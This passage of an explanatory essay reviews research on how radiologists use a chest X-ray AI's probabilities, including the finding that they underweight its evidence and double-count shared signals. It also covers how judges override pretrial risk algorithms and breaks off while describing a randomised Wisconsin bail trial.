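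In the experiment's four conditions, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs such as temperature and pulse, and laboratory results. It can change how a radiologist interprets an image. For example, a white patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia, and without one, cancer becomes more likely.

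The AI was CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients. It used only the image, so it lacked the patient history that the radiologists had. It gave no reasons and did not mark where on the image it had found a problem. Newer systems may well be more accurate, so the experiment is better evidence of how radiologists use a probability than of what AI can now add.

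The researchers told the participants that earlier research had found the AI to be at or near expert level. They also showed them its output for 50 example X-rays and tested their understanding of the instructions. In a survey at the end, only 16% said the AI was inaccurate.

Radiologists differ widely in skill, so comparing a group that had the AI with one that did not would have taken a very large number of them, and they are expensive to hire. Instead, each radiologist worked both with and without the AI. The researchers did this in three ways.

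| Design | Radiologists | Cases for each radiologist | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients, seen once each, 15 in each condition | Compares different patients |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients, each seen in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a patient |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients, each read first without the AI and then with it | A second look might help by itself |

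The gap in the second design is a *washout period*, meant to let radiologists forget what they had seen. It seems to have worked, because radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's probability when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The three designs gave similar results.

For each possible finding, the radiologist moved a slider to show how likely it was, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: *airspace opacity*, a white patch on the lung, and *cardiomediastinal abnormality*, a problem with the heart or the central part of the chest, such as an enlarged heart. Because a slider lets radiologists move part of the way towards the AI, their answers can't always be classed as accepting or rejecting its advice. The researchers instead measured how far each answer was from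 the correct one.

### The panel's verdict as the correct answer

To decide what the correct answers were, the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years of experience, to read all 324 cases with the clinical history. They averaged the five specialists' probabilities for each finding and counted the finding as present if the average was above 50%. They call the result the *diagnostic standard*.

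Agarwal and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean agreement with the panel of five experts, and accept that the panel can be wrong about a patient. They argue that nothing better was available because many chest conditions have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for example, can be confirmed only by imaging, surgery or an autopsy. Where a test exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease, so using only tested patients would distort the sample. The researchers also argue that patients would probably benefit if diagnoses moved closer to the combined opinion of several highly experienced specialists, and note that the US Food and Drug Administration often uses similar panels to evaluate medical AI.

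The participants seem to have performed about as well as radiologists do in practice. They disagreed with the panel about 19% of the time on the two main findings, the same rate as the Stanford radiologists who originally read these X-rays.

### AUC and the average results

Agarwal and colleagues compare the AI with the radiologists by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of sick patients that a reader flags against the share of healthy patients that the reader flags, at every possible cut-off for flagging. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

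Suppose a radiologist estimates the probability of a disease at 80%, 60% and 30% for three patients who have it, and at 50% and 10% for two who don't. There are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The sick patient has the higher probability in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving all five probabilities would not change the AUC, which depends only on their order. A radiologist can therefore have a high AUC and still give probabilities that are much too high or too low.

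The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The researchers also calculated the AUC of an ideal combination, which weighted each radiologist's unaided probability and the AI's as well as possible. It was 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, though even the ideal combination would have beaten the AI by only 0.03.

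Seeing the AI's probabilities shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not bring their answers closer to the panel's. Without the AI or the history, their average error was 22.6 percentage points, counting a finding as 100% if the panel judged it present and 0% if not. With the AI, the error was 0.3 points larger, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5 points smaller to 1.1 points larger. There was no augmentation, and the interval is consistent with only a very small one. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

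The experiment was large enough to find the expected benefit. The researchers based its size on a pilot in which the AI had improved accuracy on airspace opacity by 1.5 percentage points, and they collected more readings than their calculation required (Rajpurkar 2024, *Reporting Summary*).

Clinical history did reduce the average deviation from the panel, by 0.9 points, or 4.0%. Showing the history and the AI probabilities together brought no significant extra benefit.

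### Results under other standards

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other definitions of the correct answer. Two of these definitions replaced the panel with the average opinion of the other participants, using only readings made without the AI. The table shows how the AI ranked under each definition and how much adding only the AI or only the history changed the radiologists' average deviation from the correct answer. A negative number means they came closer to it.

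| Definition of the correct answer | Radiologists with a lower AUC than the AI | Change with AI (points) | Change with history (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel average above 50% (main analysis) | 78% | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Panel average above 30% | 78% | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Panel average itself, not converted to present or absent | not applicable | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Main definition, only cases where the panel was clearly on one side | 61% | +0.7 | −0.4 |
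| Other participants' average, X-ray and history | 43% | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other participants' average, X-ray only | 48% | +1.9 | +0.3 |

On average, the AI never helped much under any definition of the correct answer. The largest change, 1.9 points for the worse, is probably an artefact, because the correct answer in that case was defined as the average opinion of radiologists who had no AI. Anyone who moves towards the AI's prediction tends to move away from that average.

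The AI's lead over the radiologists is less secure. Measured against the participants' own pooled opinion, the AI performed slightly below the middle of the group. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their alternative definitions of the correct answer agree with the main one in at least 88.9% of cases, but the panel judged only about 15% of cases positive and the participants about 11%. These figures imply that the participants' pooled opinion confirmed only about half of the panel's positive findings. It is unclear which was closer to the truth, because the panel was more specialised but the participants' average drew on about 16 readings per case, against the panel's five. Even by the participants' standard, an ideal combination beat 63% to 65% of the radiologists, so they could still have gained from the AI.

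The benefit of clinical history also depends on the standard. The panel had read the history, so radiologists who read it too would tend to agree with the panel more. The benefit disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray, and it was not significant in cases where the panel clearly favored one answer. The history may still have been useful, since a standard set without it can't measure its value, but these results make the 4.0% gain weaker evidence that it helped.

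### Gains and losses that cancelled out

The average effect was nearly zero, but it differed greatly between cases. When the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, the judgments of radiologists who saw it came significantly closer to the panel's. When the AI gave a middling probability, their judgments moved further from the panel's and they made more wrong decisions about treatment. They also seemed to improve when the AI gave 60% to 80%, but too few patients were in that range to be sure.

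A middling AI probability can make a radiologist less accurate even when it leans the right way. Suppose a patient does not have the finding, and a radiologist working alone would put its probability at 10%. The AI's probability is 40%, and after seeing it the radiologist goes up to 16%. Both probabilities are still below 50%, but the radiologist is now 16 points off instead of 10. Consistent with this, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not.

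The AI's probabilities may also have been too high. In the first design they averaged about 31%, while the panel judged the two main findings present in about 15% of cases. AUC does not measure this kind of error because it depends only on how the AI ranks patients. A radiologist who took the probabilities at face value would have become too suspicious, even though the ranking was good.

Extra information should not, on average, hurt someone who weighs it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's probability with their own judgement. They conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

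They also grouped cases by how sure the radiologist was without the AI. The AI helped when the radiologist had been unsure and did harm when the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent. This result is less reliable than the one based on the AI's probability, because a radiologist's answers vary from one reading to the next. A radiologist might give the same healthy patient a probability of 5% one day and 15% another. If the 5% came first, the case is grouped as confident, and the later 15% looks like harm from the AI even if the AI had no effect. Unsure answers can likewise seem to improve when the AI had no effect. The AI's probability for a given X-ray is always the same, so grouping cases by it avoids this problem.

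Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, grouped the answers of 140 of the radiologists on 15 findings by how wrong the AI was. They measured error against the panel's average probability. When the AI was within 20 points of the panel, radiologists improved by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, they got worse by 16.8 points. Only 371 answers fell in the second group, compared with 176,130 in the first. Probabilities that were too high did more harm than those equally far too low, as one would expect if the AI was already making radiologists too suspicious.

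### Which radiologists gained

On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. About half would seem to improve by luck even if the AI had no effect on anyone, but Yu and colleagues adjusted for chance and still found real differences in how the AI affected radiologists. The half who benefited most gained an estimated 0.5 points on average across the 15 findings, while the other half lost 0.4. These differences are modest, since unaided error ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

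Yu and colleagues then looked for ways to predict which radiologists would gain from AI. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict it, either separately or together. Nor did weaker radiologists consistently gain more. If researchers use the same cases to measure both a radiologist's skill and the gain from AI, an unlucky run of mistakes without AI makes the radiologist look weaker and the gain look larger. When Yu and colleagues deliberately analysed the data this way, they found a strong link between weakness and gain, but it disappeared when they measured skill on one set of patients and gains on another. They recommend that hospitals test how each radiologist responds to an AI before deciding who should use it.

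Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the data from all 227 radiologists to identify a possible predictor of who gains from AI. The predictor is *calibration*, or how closely a person's average confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with smaller gaps gained more from the AI. A one-standard-deviation improvement in calibration went with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points (0.06 to 0.93). Among radiologists with similar calibration, the less accurate ones gained more. This makes sense if people who make more mistakes have more to gain from advice, but can use it well only if they know how far to trust themselves.

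Calibration, or how well radiologists judged their own accuracy, was linked to how well they used AI only when Martin compared radiologists of similar accuracy. The link was no longer significant in several variations of the analysis, including one limited to readings with clinical history. Martin did not register the analysis in advance, and the data cannot show whether teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy better would help them use AI.

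His measure of accuracy also differs from the one in the main experiment. He scored each answer as right or wrong across 15 findings, and radiologists improved slightly with the AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%. The panel judged only about 6% of these findings present, so a radiologist who always answered "absent" would have scored about 94%. This gain could come largely from fewer false alarms, so it is little evidence that radiologists missed fewer diseases with the AI.

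## How the radiologists weighed the AI's probabilities

Agarwal and colleagues blame two mistakes for the harm done by the AI's middling probabilities. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which mostly wastes good advice. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although much of it came from the same X-ray, and this can make advice harmful.

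### Correct updating in odds

The rule for combining evidence is simplest to state in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 90% is 9 to 1. To update correctly, a person multiplies their odds that a patient has a disease by the *likelihood ratio* of the new evidence, which is how many times more likely that evidence is when the disease is present than when it is absent.

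Suppose that 20% of patients have a certain finding, and that an AI with accurate probabilities gives one patient 90%. The AI's evidence has raised the odds from 1:4 to 9:1, a likelihood ratio of 36. A radiologist who saw nothing informative in the patient's X-ray would still be at the base rate of 20%. If the two opinions rest on separate evidence, the radiologist should multiply 1:4 by 36 and end at 9:1, or 90%. A radiologist whose own reading of the X-ray had led to 50% should end at 36:1, or 97%, which is higher than either opinion alone because both sets of evidence favor the finding.

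Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so the correct log-odds after seeing the AI's probability are the person's own log-odds plus the logarithm of the AI's likelihood ratio.

### Two weights

Agarwal and colleagues adapt a formula that the economist David Grether used in 1980 to study how people depart from this rule. It puts a weight on each part of the sum:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log-likelihood ratio of the AI's signal + *d* × the person's own log-odds.

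The person updates correctly if both weights are 1 and the likelihood ratio is right. *Automation neglect* means *b* is smaller than *d*, so the person gives the AI's evidence less weight than their own. *Automation bias* means *b* is larger than *d*.

The estimates for the two main findings were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. In the example above, the AI's likelihood ratio of 36 is raised to the power 0.26, which gives about 2.5. The radiologist's own odds of 0.25 are raised to the power 0.88, which gives about 0.30. Multiplying the two results gives odds of 0.75, so this radiologist would report a probability of about 43% when the correct answer is 90%.

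Someone who ignored the AI, as early accounts said the radiologists did, would have *b* = 0 and *d* = 1 and would stay at 20%. In this example, the radiologists moved about a third of the way from 20% to 90%, a substantial shift but smaller than it should have been. They also did worse with the AI when its predictions were uncertain, which is evidence that they were using it, since advice cannot hurt a person who ignores it.

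### Counting the same shadow twice

The likelihood ratio of 36 was correct only because the AI's evidence was separate from the radiologist's. In the experiment, both read the same X-ray. Their probabilities would tend to rise together anyway, since both are usually higher for sick patients. But even among patients whom the panel of specialists judged healthy, the radiologists' unaided probabilities were higher where the AI's were higher, so the same misleading features probably affected both.

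To combine the AI's opinion correctly with their own, a person must consider how much it adds to what they already know. *Signal dependence neglect* means treating the two opinions as independent evidence instead.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a finding, and the radiologist and the AI each give one patient a 30% probability of having it because of the same faint shadow. Relative to the base rate, the AI's 30% has a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. A radiologist who gave both opinions full weight and overlooked that they rest on the same shadow would raise the estimate to 62%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist raises it to about 40%. If the AI's estimate rests only on that shadow, it adds no information and the correct probability is still 30%.

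About two of those ten extra points come from *d* being below 1, which pulls a person's own estimate towards 50% whatever probability the AI gives. The rest come from counting the shadow twice.

Overlooking the overlap can even move a person's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist in this setting puts the probability of disease at 60% and the AI puts it at 20%. The AI would usually give a higher probability to an X-ray that looks this suspicious to a radiologist, so its 20% should lower the radiologist's estimate. But 20% is also above the base rate of 10%, so under the estimated weights it counts as evidence for the disease and raises the radiologist's estimate to about 64%.

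### Why only some mistakes do harm

Harm here means that a radiologist makes a worse decision with the AI than without it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate from the participants' treatment recommendations that the typical radiologist considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed finding. A radiologist with that view should recommend follow-up when the probability of a finding is above one in three.

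A radiologist who underweights the AI (*b* below 1) but keeps *d* at 1 and makes no other mistake updates in the correct direction, but not far enough. If an update changes the decision, a full update would have changed it too. If it doesn't, the radiologist makes the same decision as without the AI. The AI's advice therefore either improves the decision or leaves it unchanged. In the first example, the radiologist goes from 20% to 43%, passes the one-in-three threshold and recommends follow-up, which is also the right decision at 90%.

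Automation bias, which means giving the AI's evidence too much weight, can push a radiologist's estimate past the correct probability. If the evidence should raise the estimate from 20% to 30%, giving it double weight raises it to about 42%, and the radiologist may order an unnecessary follow-up.

Overlooking the overlap can worsen decisions even when a person underweights the AI. In the shadow example, the radiologist goes from 30% to 40% and now recommends follow-up. Of ten such patients, three have the finding. Following up all ten causes seven false alarms, which are as bad as three and a half missed findings, while following up none misses three. The AI has made the decision slightly worse, although the radiologist gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight.

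The guarantee for underweighting holds only if *d* is exactly 1. With *d* at 0.88, a radiologist who starts at 32% and receives uninformative advice reports 34%, which crosses the decision threshold. Agarwal and colleagues consider 0.88 close enough to 1 for the argument to apply, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out 1, so this pull towards 50% could cause a small part of the harm.

This account explains why the damage was mostly in cases where the AI was unsure. The panel identified the two main findings in about 15% of cases, so an AI probability of 30% or 40% is well above the base rate and looks like new evidence of disease. But the radiologist has often already seen the same ambiguous patch and allowed for it. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own on average, though correct updating would have lowered it.

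### How the researchers chose the model

To estimate the weights, the researchers needed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient both with and without the AI, which only 68 of the 227 radiologists provided. To work out what the correct update would have been, they trained a program to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's, and tested it on patients it had not trained on. A radiologist's answers vary from one reading to the next, so the researchers used other radiologists' opinions of the same patient to correct for that noise.

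They then compared three models of how the radiologists combined the evidence.

| Model | *b* | *d* | Misfit (J-statistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks the overlap, considers one finding at a time | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allows for the overlap, considers one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allows for the overlap, uses the probabilities of all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The J-statistic measures whether a model's errors are related to information it should have accounted for, such as the AI's probability, and a lower value is better. Statistical tests rejected the second and third models in favour of the first (*p* < 0.001) but did not distinguish the second from the third. In all three models *b* is below *d*, so the evidence for automation neglect does not depend on which model is right.

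A second check sorted the readings by how overlooking the overlap would affect the update. The table shows how much the AI changed the radiologists' average error, in percentage points, and the change each model predicts. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Effect of overlooking the overlap | Share of readings | Observed | Both mistakes | Underweighting only | Correct updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
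| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −1.8 | −14.3 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | +2.3 | −6.0 | −8.5 |

Only the model with both mistakes predicts the harm in the last two rows. The observed gains and losses almost cancel when weighted by each row's share, which fits the average effect of nearly zero. But the model gets the sizes of the effects badly wrong. It predicts an improvement of 1.8 points in the first row, where the radiologists improved by 9.5. The sorting also depends on each radiologist's unaided reading, which is noisy, so chance may have exaggerated some of the observed differences.

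### Objections to the account

The researchers registered the experiment in advance, but not this model or the tests between its versions, so they could have arrived at it after seeing the data. This is less worrying because the same model came out best both with all the findings for which the AI gave a probability (*b* = 0.26, *d* = 1.07) and with only the overall judgement of whether the X-ray was abnormal (*b* = 0.24, *d* = 0.89). A different statistical method gave the same weights for this model. But it changed *b* in the third model from 0.53 to −0.01, so the figures for the other models are much less stable.

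The sample is also narrow for its size, because 33 of the 68 radiologists behind the estimates worked for a single healthcare system in Vietnam.

The size of the automation neglect depends heavily on how one interprets the radiologists' own probabilities. When people give something a 20% chance, it may happen more or less often than that. When the researchers replaced each unaided probability with the actual frequency of disease behind it, the weights became almost equal, at *b* = 0.60 and *d* = 0.64. With those weights, the radiologist in the first example would end at about 78% instead of 43%. The model in which radiologists overlook the overlap still fitted better than its rivals, but all three fitted much worse than before. Double counting is therefore the more robust finding, and part of the apparent neglect of the AI may come from how radiologists use a probability scale.

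Agarwal and colleagues did not test a model in which radiologists allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own but take the AI's probabilities at face value. Those probabilities were probably too high, so some of what looks like double counting may be misplaced trust in them.

The researchers tested the idea that radiologists only ever revise upwards, perhaps because they fear being sued for a missed disease. In the simplest version, a radiologist reports whichever is higher, their own probability or the AI's. Such a radiologist could never benefit when the AI is confident that a finding is absent, but the participants improved most clearly in those cases, by lowering their estimates. The two-mistake model also fitted the data better.

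Lack of effort is another possible explanation. In two of the three designs, the researchers offered randomly chosen radiologists a chance to win a $120 gift card for accurate answers. Those radiologists moved about 2 points closer to the AI's probabilities than the others, but the AI did not help them noticeably more. The difference in how much it helped was 0.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

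The weights are averages, and estimates for individual radiologists vary around similar values. A low *b* could mean that radiologists reason badly about probabilities, or that they reason well but believe the AI is less accurate than it is. Agarwal and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

### Algorithm aversion

Agarwal and colleagues compare the neglect they found to *algorithm aversion*, a term from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In the 2015 experiments, people decided whether their pay should depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model forecast, and therefore seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

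Algorithm aversion is a different phenomenon, which concerns whether people use an algorithm at all after seeing it make mistakes. The radiologists saw the AI's probability whether they wanted it or not, and their instructions did not promise feedback on individual cases. Aversion also cannot explain double counting, which gives the AI's evidence too much weight.

People may also underweight advice regardless of who gives it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reanalyses an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) in which participants received the same advice labelled as coming from a person or from an AI. They changed their estimates by similar amounts under both labels. Kovach and colleagues also looked for aversion in their own experiment, which gave no feedback. They found little sign that participants gave less weight to an AI recommendation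 when the previous one must have looked wrong to them.

When people learn whether an AI was right, they seem to react too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the correct direction, but by only about half the correct amount. That average combines the AI's successes and failures, so people may react more strongly to failures, but the result does not suggest that they abandon an AI after a few mistakes.

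Radiologists may become less resistant to an AI after long experience with it in a hospital. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they were averse to the AI, although the drop alone does not show whether they were judging the AI better or checking it less.

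### The same mistakes with other people and other AI

Kovach and colleagues' own experiment tested a different kind of advice. They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked them to estimate the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw whether an AI classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimates. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before its advice and 66% after it, and 91% of them would have done better by copying it.

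Fitting the two-weight formula gave *b* = 0.51 and *d* = 0.78, which again indicates automation neglect. Half of the participants also learned how often the AI was right for people over and under 21, but they used its advice in much the same way as the others. The participants who were most confident in their own estimates gave the AI less weight. This may help explain why, in Martin's analysis, the radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained more from the AI.

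But the formula described these participants poorly. Participants who had been almost sure that the person was under 21, at 2.5% on average, moved to 32% after hearing "more likely over 21", while the fitted weights predicted a move to only about 10%. Those closer to 50% moved much less, and in 79% of all cases participants did not change their estimate. Under a simpler rule, participants keep their estimate if it already agrees with the advice and otherwise move part of the way towards 50%. This rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in the answers, compared with 42% for the two-weight formula.

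Kovach and colleagues found hints of similar behaviour in the radiologists' data, where the AI's confident probabilities moved radiologists most when they were confident of the opposite. The formula may therefore be wrong for radiologists who are nearly certain. It seems more reliable near the cut-off for follow-up, because Agarwal and colleagues found almost the same cut-off when they let the weights vary with the strength of the evidence.

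The closest test with newer AI is *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), which shares two authors with the radiology study. Online participants judged whether statements were true, with the help of probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When GPT-4o was confident, participants did worse than if they had followed it, so they again followed the AI too little. But this time the cause was that they reacted too strongly to their own impressions, while reacting to GPT-4o's probabilities about as strongly as they should have. In the formula, that is roughly a *b* of 1 and a *d* above 1.

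Both patterns count as automation neglect, because *b* is below *d* in each, but they need different remedies. Evidence of the AI's accuracy might help people who underrate it, while people who overrate themselves need to learn how often they are wrong. The fact-checkers were not professionals and had a different task, so their overconfidence does not show that the radiologists were overconfident too.

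Underweighting has appeared with several kinds of people and AI. Signal dependence neglect has much less support outside radiology. The experiment with faces assumed it in the main analysis without testing for it, and none of the trials of doctors with language models described earlier measured it. It could easily occur in those trials, since a doctor and a chatbot that read the same written case have the same evidence about the patient.

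*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that the mistake of treating the AI's opinion as independent does no harm when the person's evidence and the AI's do not overlap. That suggests changing the AI instead of the person. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring, who co-wrote the radiology study, proposed training AI tools to concentrate on information that the human is not using. Such a tool might be less accurate by itself than one trained on everything, but a radiologist would be right to treat its opinion as independent.

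## Judges overriding a pretrial risk algorithm

The radiologists and their AI worked mostly from the same X-ray, and the patient's history helped the radiologists only slightly. A judge who sees a risk score may be better placed to improve on it, because the judge often knows things about the defendant that the algorithm leaves out. Two studies of real bail decisions tested whether judges use that advantage well. In one, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm they could overrule, but in the other, the algorithm alone did worse than the judge.

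### Meehl's broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overruling a formula, which is that a person can know a rare, decisive fact that the formula lacks. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he broke his leg this morning. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data behind it.

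Later research gives little sign that people often benefit from such facts. In a 1996 preface, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cites a count of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgement with formulas. Clinicians did better in at most 5% of them. But comparing clinicians with formulas is different from letting clinicians correct a formula.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in courts, points out that a judge may notice a defendant's remorse or gang tattoo, which no database records. But the judge may also respond to the defendant's manner or to the judge's own tiredness, which reveal little or nothing about risk.

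### From a score to a recommendation

After an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant can go free until the case ends. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, judges there are supposed to release most defendants and consider only the risk of *misconduct*, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. This makes their decisions easier to evaluate than sentencing decisions, where a judge may also weigh punishment and deterrence.

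The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, past convictions, pending charges and whether they are on parole. It converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A fixed table turns the two scores into a recommendation, and a 6 for new arrest always leads to a recommendation to detain. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases and release in the rest, often with regular check-ins.

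The judge receives the scores and the recommendation in a report that also contains information the algorithm ignores, including the details of the charge, the defendant's address, race and gender, and any warnings from a pretrial officer, for example about mental illness. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes. The researchers could therefore see most of what the judges saw.

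Judges could overrule the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The recommendation still influenced them, as the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

### The selective labels problem

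Evaluating an override requires knowing what the defendant would have done if released. Courts can observe this when a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice, but not when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, because a person in jail has almost no chance to miss court or commit a new crime outside. This is the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision under study determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Researchers therefore cannot simply count in court records how many overrides were mistakes and how many corrected the algorithm.

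Counting only the released defendants would give a biased answer. Suppose a judge detains ten people the algorithm would have released, because she has good reason to think they will flee. If she is right, the algorithm's record looks better than it should, because its ten mistakes never appear in the data. Guessing the missing outcomes doesn't help much. When Angelova and colleagues assumed that every detained person would have behaved well, and then that every one would have misbehaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

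The researchers used the court's rota to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if judges had released everyone whose risk score fell below a given cut-off, as the algorithm would have recommended with that cut-off. Judges worked rotating shifts around the clock, so for people arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determined which judge they got. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released many more than others. For defendants below the cut-off, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100% to get the estimate.

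A judge might also overrule the algorithm because she wants to release more people, not because she disagrees about who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 85% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 85% with the lowest scores. Any difference in misconduct then comes from whom they released, not how many.

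### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

An estimated 90% of the judges (standard error 6 points) had a higher misconduct rate among the people they released than the algorithm would have had. On average the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher, a gap equal to about 15% of the average misconduct rate. Angelova and colleagues calculate that this amounts to roughly 300 additional offences a year. The abstract of the version later published in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same 90%.

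They also estimated that 69% of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had released the same share of defendants at random. The standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. Of the people judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. If both figures are right, the people in jail would have been less likely to commit misconduct than the people who went free. But the 14.7% has a standard error of 1 point, so the difference could be due to chance.

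The other 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, and not just by luck. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge whose estimated misconduct rate was 1 point worse than the algorithm's in the earlier half was on average 0.69 points worse in the later half.

The study shows that most judges did not achieve synergy, but it does not show whether the score improved their decisions, because it included no judges who worked without the algorithm.

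The conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the trend line can be trusted out to 100%. Other ways of drawing the line gave similar results, and in a version that relied on it less, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The second is that judges are trying to prevent misconduct. A judge who cares mostly about violent crime might look unskilled when missed court dates count equally. But when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse. At least 74% did worse in every subgroup of defendants examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge.

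### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others. The two groups also did not differ significantly in experience, gender, race, party or legal training. The only significant difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

The researchers split the judges into those who had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm and all the rest. This is a generous definition of a good judge, because the second group can include judges who probably did slightly worse than the algorithm. The second group still had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm, while the first had 3.5 points more.

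The better and weaker judges treated the facts that the algorithm also used in almost the same way, but they differed in how they used the rest of the report. Weaker judges were less likely than better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult or flagged by a pretrial officer, although those facts did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

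Weaker judges also released fewer unrelated defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for homicide or another very violent crime while awaiting trial. Their release rate for these defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance.

The better judges' results may have another explanation. These judges were more likely to attach conditions to release, such as drug treatment (9 points more often) or supervision (13 points), whereas the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision themselves prevent misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage comes from these conditions rather than from knowing whom to release.

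### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial in which a judge decided some cases without the algorithm. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chooses between a *signature bond*, which lets the person go free without depositing money, and *cash bail*, which requires a deposit first. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), scores people on their age and criminal history, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for one of the two options. The researchers randomly determined whether the judge saw the recommendation in each of 1,891 cases.

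Random assignment gets around much of the selective labels problem. Nobody can say how many people needlessly faced cash bail, because that depends on how they would have behaved without it. But the two groups of cases should contain the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and the judge gives signature bonds to 600 such people without the recommendation and 620 with it. Then the judge needlessly imposed cash bail on 20 fewer people with the recommendation, whatever the total is.

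The algorithm did not decide alone for any group of defendants, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended in every case. How well it would have done alone is uncertain only where it recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash bail, about 8% of cases. For those cases, the researchers calculated the algorithm's best and worst possible results, which gives a range.

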